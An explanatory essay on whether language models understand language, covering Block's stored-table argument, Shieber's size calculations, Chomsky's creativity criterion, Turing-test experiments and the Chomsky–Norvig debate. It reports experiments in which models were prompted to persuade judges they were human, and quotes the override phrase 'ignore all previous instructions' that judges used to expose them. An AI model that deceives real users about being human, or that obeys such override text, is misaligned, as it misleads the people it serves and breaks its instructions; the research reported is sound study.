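Turing then imagined questioning the writer of a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well, the writer replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the writer says nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call a machine a mere contrivance if it could keep up answers like these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing claimed only that a machine's success in conversation gives us good grounds for supposing that it is intelligent. The stored table does not refute this claim, which is much weaker than the one Block refuted.

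Shieber describes the disagreement with two comparisons. Some people think of intelligence as being like a cold, which requires a germ as well as symptoms, so Peter can cough and stay in bed without having one. Others think of it as being like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he is only faking fluency. Understanding seems to fall between the two. Most people would be as confident that Pietro understood the conversation as that he was fluent, but partly because they know of no other way for a person to talk like that.

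The comparison between people and machines is weakest here, because we know far more about other people than what they say. They have brains like ours, and they learned to talk as children while doing things with the people and objects they were talking about. A neighbour's conversation only confirms the understanding we already had good reason to expect. We have none of that background for a language model. Its training also repeatedly adjusted it to continue text the way people who understood their subject had, which could explain its fluency even if it doesn't understand. We don't need to consider that explanation for a neighbour.

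Fluent output can still be evidence of understanding. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely a machine is to produce the output with understanding than without it. A good answer is almost no evidence if a machine without understanding would give it nine times out of ten, but strong evidence if such a machine would give it once in a million times. It is hard to estimate how often a machine without understanding would succeed, because there are so many ways to lack understanding. Someone has done the calculation for one of them, the stored table.

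### How big the table would have to be

Each character of English, given the characters before it, carries about one bit of information, which makes it about as hard to predict as a coin toss. A conversation therefore has about 2^10, or 1,024, reasonably likely ten-character continuations, and each further character doubles the number. For 1,000 characters, or about 200 words, the number is 2^1000, which is about 10^301.

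The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If every atom stored one conversation, the table could only cover conversations of up to about 266 characters. To cover 1,000 characters, each atom would have to store about 10^221 conversations. These lengths count only the characters the judge types. As McDermott points out, the machine's replies don't add entries, because the table needs only one reply to each thing the judge might have said so far.

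An atom might store more than one bit, so Shieber compares the table with the amount of information the universe could hold. He assumes one bit in every cube of space about 10^-35 metres across, the smallest size at which storage makes sense in current physics. The whole accessible universe would then hold fewer than 10^200 bits. A table of that size could cover only about 670 characters of conversation, or less than a minute of talk at 200 words a minute. Work on black holes and quantum gravity suggests a much lower limit of about 10^120 bits, which would reduce the length to about 400 characters.

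The result hardly changes even if the physics is wrong. Each additional character doubles the size of the table, so doubling the storage allows only one more character. Shieber calculates that even if his estimate of the storage were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the table could cover only about 4,000 characters, or less than five minutes of conversation. Block had proposed that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so that the recordings would fit into a space the size of a head. According to Shieber, the limit from quantum gravity applies however finely matter can be divided.

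A table that filled the universe would also be useless in conversation, because signals would take billions of years to reach most of it. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) lowers its estimate for a store the size of the universe from about 37 seconds to about 27 when signals are limited to the speed of light. For a store a mile in radius, with a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the estimate is less than six seconds.

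Block himself roughly estimated the number of hour-long conversations at 10^1500, but said the size of the table made no difference because his argument needs only a logically possible machine. He was right, because if someone defines intelligence as the capacity to hold a sensible conversation, an imaginary machine with that capacity and no intelligence is enough to refute the definition. But people who wonder whether an actual chatbot understands them aren't defending a definition, so they can ignore machines that could not exist.

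### A million sentences on a memory stick

The calculation applies only if the judge is free to say anything. A table that reproduces one finished conversation needs only as much space as the conversation itself. A million sentences of 100 characters each take up about 100 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The "millions of grammatical utterances" in the popular form of Chomsky's argument would therefore be poor evidence of understanding, even if they were all perfect. Whether the machine can respond to a question that nobody prepared it for matters much more than the number of utterances.

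Shieber uses a dartboard to explain how a sample of conversations can support a conclusion about the rest. If someone throws darts at random and three-quarters of them hit a red area, then red probably covers most of the board, and more darts make this more certain. If a machine could respond sensibly to at most half of all possible conversations, the probability that it would succeed in more than three-quarters of k randomly chosen ones is less than e^(−k/16). For 100 conversations that limit is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27.

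Real judges tend to ask predictable questions, such as where someone comes from or what the weather is like, and a small store of prepared answers would cover many of them. A careful judge can include something arbitrary in a question, such as a ten-digit number, since nobody could have prepared a separate answer for each of ten billion numbers. Someone who only reads the transcript can't tell whether the questions were chosen to suit the machine. Shieber calls a demonstration with questions chosen that way a "cooked demo", and says the only way to be sure you aren't seeing one is to ask the questions yourself.

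### What the calculation leaves open

A language model with a trillion internal numbers of 16 bits each holds about 1.6 × 10^13 bits. By the same calculation, a complete table of that size would cover only about 44 characters of questioning, or roughly nine words. A model that copes with long and unusual conversations therefore cannot be looking up a stored reply to everything the user might say. It must be using something more compact that works for many cases at once, though it may still have memorised particular passages and repeat them when a question calls for them.

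Shieber's argument does not show that a compact program that passes the test understands language. He says that he has answered only Block's argument, and that another argument against the test might succeed. Searle's Chinese room argument is unaffected, because his rulebook can be as compact as any other program. Block also described a computer that predicts your replies by calculating how every particle in your body will move. It would not need more storage for a longer conversation, and he thinks it would not be intelligent either, although this is far less obvious than with his table of stored replies. He also suggested combining a small table with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords such as "father" and building questions around them. Most people get bored and inattentive in a long test, so a machine might need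 only to match their performance.

A program that copies from a live source needs almost no storage. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, as Jones did with the chess moves. The program understands nothing, but each judge is talking to an intelligent being, the other judge. The judges could find out that this being was not the machine only if they knew how the machine was connected.

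These cases create a problem for both sides. Anyone who says that conversation shows understanding as long as the machine is compact, or as long as it isn't passing on messages, has accepted Block's conclusion that the internal process matters. But Shieber has shown that we can learn something about that process from conversation, since a few minutes of free questioning are enough to rule out a complete table. Anyone who insists that output reveals nothing about mechanism has to explain how questioning can rule one out.

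### Descartes and the creative use of language

More than 300 years before Turing, Descartes proposed using speech to tell people from machines. In his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, he accepted that a machine might utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when someone touched it in a certain place. But he did not think it could arrange words in different ways to reply appropriately to whatever was said to it, as even the dullest people can. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, traces how Descartes' follower Géraud de Cordemoy extended the test in 1668. Cordemoy wanted the other party to give him ideas that were new to him but relevant to what he was already thinking about.

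Chomsky adopted these observations under the name "creative aspect of language use". Carchidi identifies three features that must be present together. Ordinary speech is free from control by stimuli, so a situation may prompt a remark but does not cause it. Someone who sees a painting may say "Dutch", "it's crooked", or nothing. Speech is also unbounded, because people can produce endlessly many new sentences. Finally, it is appropriate, because other people can see that a remark fits the situation and follow the thought behind it. A parrot's "hello" is not new and is usually not appropriate, while a random string of words may be new but does not fit the situation.

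Chomsky can consistently say that fooling a jury establishes nothing and present the Cartesian test, which also judges by what a creature says, as ordinary science. He does not use the creative aspect of language to find out who has a mind, so a machine that talked as creatively as people do would not have passed any test he endorses. As Carchidi explains, Chomsky treats this creativity as a fact about human beings that a theory of language has to address. In *The Galilean Challenge*, Chomsky says that linguists have made considerable progress in understanding the internal system that makes such speech possible, but that its free creative use "remains a mystery".

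He does, however, treat what people say, and how they interpret what others say, as evidence about an internal system. In the same essay, Chomsky compares "Birds that fly instinctively swim", which can mean either that they fly instinctively or that they swim instinctively, with "Instinctively, birds that fly swim". The second sentence can only be about instinctive swimming, although "fly" is nearer to "instinctively" than "swim" is. From people's reactions to such sentences, and from experiments with children of about three, he infers that the rules in a speaker's head depend on a sentence's structure, not on the distance between words. In his terms, the reactions are performance and the rules are competence.

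Chomsky can refuse to draw the same conclusion about a machine, since he assumes that human speakers share a biological capacity for language, and a machine doesn't have it. A machine's similar reaction to the sentence about birds could therefore have a different cause. This is a reason to treat the machine's output as weaker evidence, but still as evidence, and it depends on facts about the machine.

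### Do language models use language creatively?

*The Post-Turing Test* (2025), a blog post about Descartes and artificial intelligence, argues that language models have overtaken the old standard. It applies the linguist Wilhelm von Humboldt's phrase "infinite use of finite means" to programs that learn from a limited amount of text and then produce new text that suits its context. This describes chatbots reasonably well in terms of novelty and fit, the two features that a reader can check. If Descartes had predicted only that no machine could reply appropriately to whatever people said to it, he would now look wrong, or nearly so.

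Carchidi denies that language models meet the standard, mainly because he thinks they are controlled by stimuli. A model produces a likely continuation of its input, and it does not stay silent or start a conversation unless someone has given it instructions that lead to this. Programmers usually add some randomness to its choice of words, but that does not make the choice free. Carchidi accepts that models can combine words in endlessly many ways, which he calls "weak" unboundedness. The strong kind requires the sentences to express thoughts, and he doubts that models' sentences do. He also accepts that chatbots give suitable answers, but he attributes this to developers training them to meet users' expectations. He therefore considers their answers functional, not appropriate in Descartes' sense.

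The objection about training is the least convincing of these. Children also learn what is appropriate to say partly from how other people react, and we don't think an adult's polite remarks are merely functional because a parent once insisted on "please". Doubting that there is a thought behind a model's sentence doesn't show that the model lacks understanding, because that is the point in dispute.

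Freedom from stimuli is a real difference between a chatbot that waits for a question and a person who speaks up unasked. But it is hard to know what would count as having that freedom. A programmer could easily set a model to run all day and write to people whenever it calculated that it had something to tell them, and Carchidi could say that it was still following instructions. We can't list the causes of a person's remark, and Chomsky and Carchidi treat speech as uncaused. A sceptic will suspect that the causes exist in the brain and the speaker's past but are too complicated to trace. If so, people and models might differ only in how much we know about what makes them speak.

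Carchidi argues that passing Turing's test, which language models may already have done or may soon do, would not amount to passing Descartes' test, because a machine in an imitation game has no choice but to take part. He concedes that the same problem affects any search for creative speech in a machine that people have set up and prompted, and calls the search "nearly self-defeating". A transcript can show that a reply was new and suited the conversation, but not that nothing caused it, even when both speakers are human.

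## Do people mistake language models for humans?

People do mistake language models for humans, at least when someone has told the model what sort of person to be. In the best-known experiment, judges exchanged text messages with a person and a language model at the same time. They took the model for the person in 73% of games when its instructions gave it a character to play, and in 36% without one. Much simpler programs had fooled people before, by playing characters from whom little is expected.

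### ELIZA and Eugene Goostman

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966) imitated a psychiatrist, a role that suits a program with no knowledge of the world. If a patient says that her father never listened to her, a therapist can reply "Tell me more about your father", but almost anyone else who kept responding this way would seem evasive. Even though ELIZA had no such knowledge, people credited it with understanding them, a tendency researchers call the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone.

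The chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, so judges could put its clumsy English down to his being foreign and its ignorance down to his age. In 2014, the organisers of a contest marking sixty years since Turing's death announced that Goostman had passed the Turing test. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues explain in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) that the announcement relied on Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from a human after five minutes. Turing was forecasting how well machines would do, not setting a threshold for passing the test.

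### Jones and Bergen's experiment

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026, first released in 2025) tested modern language models in the harder version of the game, where the judge can compare the machine directly with a real person. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the person competing against a machine. The judge saw the two conversations side by side and had up to five minutes to decide which was with the human. A typical conversation had only eight messages, about four of them from the judge.

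The machines were ELIZA and three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Each language model received written instructions, called a prompt, before the conversation began. The basic prompt told it to convince the judge that it was human, and gave background such as the rules of the game and recent news. A longer prompt also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

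Over 1,023 games, judges picked each system over the real person this often:

| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the judges were trying. If they had guessed at random, ELIZA would have scored about 50%. It scored 23%, so they could usually identify a weak machine. But GPT-4o, a far more capable program, did no better. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, and one explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude". This is almost the reverse of the ELIZA effect, since these judges took the program for a person because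 it was unhelpful.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score. Bergen suggests in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's press release about the study, that the models can appear human but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". He and Jones don't think the need for a persona undermines the result, because every program needs instructions of some kind and a model could be trained to behave this way without a prompt. That is a fair defence of the claim that the models passed, but the 73% is the score of a combination the researchers chose after trying five prompts on seven models and keeping what worked best. An ordinary chatbot with no instructions would say yes if a judge asked whether it was an AI, and would fail the test.

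### Another Goostman?

Temtsin and colleagues see a resemblance to Goostman in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory. In that experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), each judge talked to a single partner, and judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. GPT-4 had instructions to be young and sassy, not to know very much and to be bad at maths. A judge who had no one else for comparison could easily excuse a weak answer from such a character.

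Low expectations help a machine less when the judge is also talking to a real person. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can make a model fail in this version of the game but cannot make it succeed, because it has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with. This slightly overstates the case, because if both conversations make sense, the judge may have only slang or a typing error to go on, and a trick can then decide the game. But a trick would rarely help a model that could not hold a sensible conversation.

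### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the other party's day or job, for example, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned style (27%), such as a typing error, or how the conversation flowed (23%). Some could say only that they had a feeling.

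Questions about human experiences were among the least effective. People have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces that a model has plenty to imitate. Judges were right most often when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few judges did this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Judges also tended to be right when they chose the party who didn't know something as the human, so a machine has to hide how much it knows to pass, which is odd for a test of intelligence.

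### How can a machine beat a real person?

A score of 50% is what we would expect if judges couldn't tell the model from the person. A score of 73% is stranger, because it means the judges were responding to some difference between the two, and would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every choice.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked real people, though it was obviously not more human. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each conversation with their own ideas of how people and AIs talk, and that GPT-4.5's persona sounded more like their idea of a person, and less like their idea of an AI, than many real people did. They suggest that the human players might have done equally well if they too had been told to be introverted and use slang. Strictly, being picked more often makes a machine distinguishable from a person, but judges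 would probably also favour one player if both were human.

A pass mark of 50% departs from Turing, who wanted to compare the machine's results with those of the game between a man and a woman. Temtsin and colleagues ran that game, and their judges correctly identified the man and the woman in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is not reliably different from guessing. The two standards may therefore be about equally hard for a machine to meet.

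### Longer games and newer models

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and conversations of exactly fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. In the five-minute games on the same website, LLaMa had won 65% and ELIZA 27%. Either drop could be chance because the samples are small, but together they suggest that extra time helps judges a little, though not enough to tell the language models from humans.

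Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result with no time limit. Only one of their 37 judges mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. They suspect that short games explain other researchers' positive results. Their own judges took about fourteen minutes on average, but they found no sign that longer games led to more correct answers. Either the model or its prompt could explain the difference. GPT-4-Turbo was older than GPT-4.5, and its prompt told it to write in formal language, which is close to the opposite of the persona that worked.

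In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the newest model in any of these games, in Finnish. They expected it to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the formal language. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 finally chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were too unsure to count. With so few judges, the experiment could have missed a modest ability to spot the machine, but most judges could not do it reliably.

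GPT-5.2 also wrote its own persona, after the researchers described the experiment and asked it for a suitable prompt. It proposed a Finn between 18 and 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and is sometimes sarcastic, and it advised against lists and constant friendliness. This weakens Bergen's suggestion that models can't work out what would make them seem human, although the researchers still had to ask. They also had the model match the length of the human's answers, so judges could not use length as a clue.

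Machines pass for human much less often when people can hear them, so Turing's decision to use text still matters a great deal. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that converse aloud. The most successful one passed for human 38% of the time in English, compared with 87% for real speakers.

### Would better judges do better?

A machine can pass for a person because the judge overlooks evidence in the text. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected answers that people and GPT-5 had written to questions about short stories, and asked human judges to tell them apart. The judges did only modestly better than chance, and worse than other judges had done with the older GPT-4. Yet a simple statistical formula that used features such as punctuation, typing errors and length separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-5 was also much better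 than the human judges at the task. The study used single answers, not live conversations.

The Finnish judges had a different problem. In 23 assessments they took colloquial language as a sign of a human writer, and they were right twice, wrong fifteen times and undecided six times. This would once have been a sensible strategy, because clumsy language usually gives people away when they imitate a group they don't belong to. The judges knew Finnish well but were mistaken about what language models can do.

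It isn't obvious who would be a better judge. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for people who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers, but not the human ones. Expert judges took part in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest from 1991 to 2019, and no program ever won its main award. The contest ended before today's language models, so we can't infer much from it about how experts would do now.

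Knowing the subject may help people spot a model more than knowing about AI does. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Knowing the person being imitated might help too. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one of themselves, using ten years of that author's messages. Friends and colleagues picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 games, but picked the system over a friend pretending to be the author in 7 of 10. Neither result is clearly different from chance, and the rules barred the personal questions that a suspicious friend would ask first.

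### Is this the whale-for-submarine mistake?

Concluding from the 73% that GPT-4.5 understands English would be the mistake Chomsky described. The effect of the persona shows this whether or not one accepts his views about words. GPT-4.5 is the same program with the same command of English whether or not it has the persona, so better understanding can't have doubled its score. A low score doesn't prove a lack of understanding either, because GPT-4o scored about the same as ELIZA despite being plainly far better at handling language. The score depends on the judge's idea of a person, the character someone has given the model, and the model's skill at playing it. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the game is a test of seeming human rather than a direct test of intelligence.

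The model's skill at imitation is still some evidence that it understands language. To stay in character when a stranger asks an unexpected question, it has to produce something its character might plausibly say, which ELIZA could not do for long. But this evidence is in the conversation, and the verdict records only which of two participants the judge took to be human, a choice that may rest on a detail as small as a missing comma.

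A supporter of Turing's test can reply that Chomsky chose observers who are easy to fool. A tourist on a ferry might mistake a submarine for a whale, but a marine biologist who followed it for a month would expect to see it breathe, feed and perhaps nurse a calf. A machine that satisfied her would be much more than a submarine. Similarly, a skilled judge with no time limit could return to earlier answers, teach the machine a new game and see whether it could play, or ask about things that nobody has written about. Shieber's argument for long tests supports this reply, since free questioning soon exhausts any stock of prepared answers.

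This is a good reply, and none of these experiments has tested it. Jones and Bergen themselves propose games of an hour or more, with expert judges from AI or psychology. The Finnish games had no time limit, but the judges were ordinary volunteers who asked only about five questions each. If a model satisfied experts who had questioned it for days, it would be hard to dismiss the result as a trick of slang and typing errors.

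Even then, the judge would be deciding whether she was talking to a person, and a machine can understand a question without answering it as a person would. An expert might identify a model because its answers about medieval tax law were too detailed for a person, or because it never seemed bored, even though it might have understood everything she asked.

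## Does good performance count as scientific success without an explanation?

Good performance can support a scientific theory of language, but someone still has to state the theory. A company could build a chatbot that satisfied even the most patient expert judge and still be unable to explain how the chatbot or a person forms a sentence. In 2011 Chomsky argued that scientists have never sought this kind of success. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, disagreed in the essay that prompted brockf to quote the submarine remark.

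### Bees on videotape

At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the growing use of models that learn probabilities from enormous amounts of data. In the transcript, *Keynote Panel* (2011), Chomsky answers that there have been some successes "but a lot of failures". He adds that many of the successes depend on a definition of success that is "novel in the history of science", because it requires only "approximating unanalyzed data".

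Bee scientists do difficult experiments, such as making bees fly to an island to find out whether they leave a scent trail. Chomsky imagined someone who instead filmed bees swarming, fed the tapes into a computer and predicted what the bees would do next. He said the predictions would be better than the bee scientists' own, but the scientists "wouldn't care because they're not trying to do that". With enough film of the leaves outside his office window, he said, a computer could likewise predict the view better than anyone in the physics department. Physicists instead study balls rolling down frictionless planes, which don't exist.

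Language models' success at predicting text does not by itself answer this complaint, because Chomsky granted that success in advance. He also accepted some uses of statistics, including one in explaining how babies pick out words from speech, which has no gaps between words. In 1955 he assumed that probabilities would be enough for this. Inside a word the next sound is fairly easy to predict, but at the end of a word almost anything can follow, so a drop in predictability should mark a boundary. Charles Yang, a former MIT student, later showed that in English this method finds syllables rather than words. It works much better when combined with the assumption that each word has one main stress, and Chomsky approved of the combination because it includes a fact about language.

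Chomsky distinguished engineering from science more sharply in an interview with Katz (2012), *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*. Once AI programs became useful, he said, researchers put the scientific questions aside. Better statistics might match the archives of *The Wall Street Journal* more and more closely, "but you learn nothing about the language". He would rather look for the basic principles first and later add the many other things that affect real speech.

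In *Straw men and Bee Science*, Mark Liberman (2011), a linguist who took courses from Chomsky as a student, points out that the bees illustrate two separate arguments. One is about the goal of science, that explanation matters more than prediction. The other is about its methods, that contrived experiments teach more than watching things in their natural state. Real bee science gives the claim about methods little support. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bees, began studying them because a distinguished scientist had concluded from laboratory experiments that they were colour-blind. Von Frisch didn't believe it because he had seen how bees behave around brightly coloured flowers. His student Martin Lindauer recorded 25 days in the life of a single bee, task by task. Liberman suspects that bee scientists would be very happy to have the flight paths of millions of bees.

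But von Frisch and Lindauer collected their observations to find out how bees navigate and share out work. Predicting where the bees would fly next would not have been enough. Liberman agrees that explanation is the key motive of science, but he disputes the idea that large collections of data get in its way. In *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* (2011), he compares the new statistical tools to the microscope and the telescope. Biologists would have had a hard time finding the theory of cells without a microscope, even though a microscope is not itself a theory.

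### Norvig's reply

Norvig accepts that engineering success is not the sole goal or measure of science. He says it shows that "something is working right", and is therefore evidence, though not proof, of a good scientific model. The strength of this evidence depends on how many bad models would have worked equally well. For example, some Roman bridges have stood for two thousand years, though their builders had hardly any theory of forces.

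He then argues that scientists need accurate facts as much as theories, and that most spend most of their time on the facts. To check this, he looked through the current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes. He judged every item to be more about modelling the world accurately than about providing insight, though he admitted that he might be biased. One paper reported that adding chlorine to an electrode made a green light-emitting device more efficient. This is weak evidence against Chomsky, because the chemists, unlike someone filming leaves, chose what to change and measured the effect. Chomsky can agree that scientists value accurate measurement and still say that they don't value approximations to unanalysed data.

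Norvig's more serious challenge is that language may be too irregular for the kind of theory Chomsky wants. He illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and insight with a spelling rule. In a trillion words of English text, "I before E" gives the right order 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers that to 75%, because words like "science", "society" and "ancient" are more common than words like "receive". A table of probabilities for every four-letter sequence could be far more accurate, but Norvig concedes that it would give no concise insight into how spelling works.

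Norvig thinks Chomsky's grammar has the same problem as the spelling rule. In 1981 Chomsky proposed that languages differ in a small number of settings, including whether speakers can leave out a pronoun. Spanish speakers can, so they say "Tengo hambre", literally "have hunger", where English speakers say "I'm hungry". But English speakers sometimes leave out pronouns too, as in "Looks like rain" and "Can't complain". Norvig concludes that linguists should not accept a framework that puts simplicity ahead of accuracy.

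A defender of Chomsky can treat "Looks like rain" the way physicists treat friction. No real ball rolls exactly as the law for a frictionless plane predicts, but this doesn't refute the law, which describes only one of the influences on the ball. Norvig answers that physicists still regard friction as part of their subject. They can measure it, add it to the calculation and predict where a real ball will stop. Linguists who set aside sentences that don't fit a principle eventually need to account for the other influences in a similar way. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the principle is false or is true but obscured by those influences.

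### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

Chomsky used the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" in 1957 to argue that statistics cannot capture grammar. It makes no sense, but English speakers recognise it as grammatical, and they reject the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". He thought it fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English, so he concluded that any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from the language.

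This would be true of a program that gave a probability of zero to everything it had not seen. Statisticians avoid the problem by "smoothing", which means reserving a little probability for combinations that have not yet turned up. Around 2000, the computer scientist Fernando Pereira tested a model that also had classes of words. Nobody tells a model of this type which words belong together. The training procedure forms the classes from the way words occur in the text, in this case newspapers, and the model then calculates:

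P(next word | current word) = the sum, over all classes, of P(class | current word) × P(next word | class)

"Green ideas" may never have appeared in the newspapers. But words that behave like nouns often follow "green", and "ideas" behaves like a noun, so the pair receives a reasonable probability.

According to Norvig, Pereira's model made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times more probable than its reversal, an average factor of about 11.5 per word. To check that the result did not come from newspapers quoting the famous sentence, Norvig repeated the test on books from 1800 to 1954. His model was much cruder, with smoothing but no word classes, yet it still made the sentence about 10,000 times more probable than its reversal.

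These results refute what Chomsky said about any statistical model, but they don't explain why the sentence is grammatical. Norvig's model had no word classes such as noun and verb, so a program evidently needs very little grammar to pass this test. Norvig agrees with Chomsky that a model that looks back a fixed number of words cannot handle all of English. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", the ending of "fiddles" depends on "she", and a speaker can add enough "evers" to put "she" out of the model's range.

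A high probability does not mean that a sentence is grammatical, either. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) compares "Snails died the old" with "The ancient crustaceans expired". GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the ungrammatical string a probability of about 2^-49 and the grammatical one about 2^-55. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. Chomsky told Katz that for the probability of a sentence, "you can get a number if you want, but it doesn't mean anything". That goes too far, because Pereira's 200,000-fold difference is between two strings with the same five words, so only word order can account for it.

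Chatbots can also imitate Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, the cognitive scientist Piantadosi (2024) asked ChatGPT for ten more like it. The results included "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly" and "Black shiny kangaroos hop playfully". Critics complained that a kangaroo could be shiny, but an idea cannot be green. Piantadosi was impressed that the program kept the grammatical pattern, and he wondered why the critics had not asked whether people would do better at writing nonsense.

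### Two cultures of statistics

Norvig took his essay's title from the statistician Leo Breiman, who described a similar division in his own field in 2001. Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. He estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to a "data modeling" culture, whose members assume that the box contains something fairly simple, such as a straight-line relationship, and use data to estimate its slope. The other 2%, along with many researchers in biology and AI, belonged to an "algorithmic modeling" culture. They look for any function that predicts new outputs well, however complicated, and don't expect it to resemble what is in the box.

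To predict which patients will return to hospital, for example, a data modeller might assume that each extra year of age adds the same amount to the risk. An algorithmic modeller might combine hundreds of decision trees that nobody could follow by hand. Language models belong to the algorithmic culture, which Norvig thinks is the one Chomsky dislikes most.

Breiman defended counting good performance as scientific success. He argued that if a statistician fits a straight line to data that don't follow one, the conclusions are about the line and not about nature. In complicated problems, many different models usually fit the data about equally well, so a good fit cannot show which of them is right. Norvig uses this point against people who insist on simple grammars, but it applies equally to anyone who takes a language model's success as proof of how people form sentences, since a quite different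 model might have done just as well.

### A false model can predict better

A false model can even give more accurate estimates than a true one. Suppose that people in one town are on average 2 cm taller than people in another, and that heights within each town have a standard deviation of 7 cm. A researcher measures five people in each town to estimate the average height in the taller one. If she correctly assumes that the averages differ and uses only the five people from the taller town, her expected squared error is 49/5 = 9.8, a typical error of about 3.1 cm. If she wrongly assumes that the averages are the same and uses all ten people, her expected squared error is 1² + 49/10 = 5.9, a typical error of about 2.4 cm. The false assumption makes her estimate 1 cm too low on average, but doubling the sample reduces the random error enough to outweigh this. With 100 people from each town,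 the true model is more accurate, with a typical error of 0.7 cm against 1.1 cm.

A linguist with the right theory could therefore make worse predictions than someone with the wrong one, particularly if the right theory has many details that nobody has measured well. Something similar happened in astronomy. Piantadosi agrees with two of his critics that the sun-centred theory of the planets once made worse predictions than the earth-centred one. Ptolemy's earth-centred system used epicycles, which are circles that travel around larger circles, and with enough of them an astronomer can match almost any path.

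Astronomers worked to fix the bad predictions, however. Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's large collection of observations to correct the orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them with his law of gravitation. Piantadosi replies to the critics that physicists constantly test their theories against data and rival theories, and that they spent $9 billion on the Large Hadron Collider to do so. He complains that Chomsky's followers rarely put their grammars through comparable tests. The history of astronomy may excuse a new theory for predicting badly at first, but it gives little reason to leave the theory untested.

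### What users need and what linguists need

Defenders of language models often treat three claims as one: that correct output is all a user needs, that good performance is evidence for a theory of language, and that a trained model is itself such a theory. The claim about users is the easiest to accept. In EdiX's thread, one commenter didn't care whether a computer understood speech when it transcribed voicemail, and wrote, "I just want it to be correct". Another had worked with formulas for sediment buildup that people find useful without knowing why they fit.

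Chomsky does not object to such users, and has said that he uses Google's translation program himself. The voicemail commenter did not think that correct output should be the final goal of science. Users do have one practical reason to care about explanations, which is to know when the program is likely to fail. But we can't infer from a program's usefulness whether linguists have learned anything from it.

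In the same thread, brockf had written that a single statistical anomaly would show that statistical learning was incomplete. Norvig replied that, by that standard, a single error would make a rule-based grammar equally wrong, and that all grammars have errors. He recognised two goals, representing the world accurately and finding satisfyingly simple explanations, and said that Chomsky had gone too far in ignoring accuracy. He considered statistical models better for both goals. A linguist asked for examples, since no one seemed to have learned much from these models about relative clauses or the passive.

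Norvig did not discuss the submarine sentence, but he agreed that a computer that could learn language as people do was a long way off. In the same year, one of the best neural networks wrote "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests", which its creators praised as mostly grammatical. Norvig's claim that engineering success is evidence matters much more now that machines produce fluent text.

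### Evidence for which theory?

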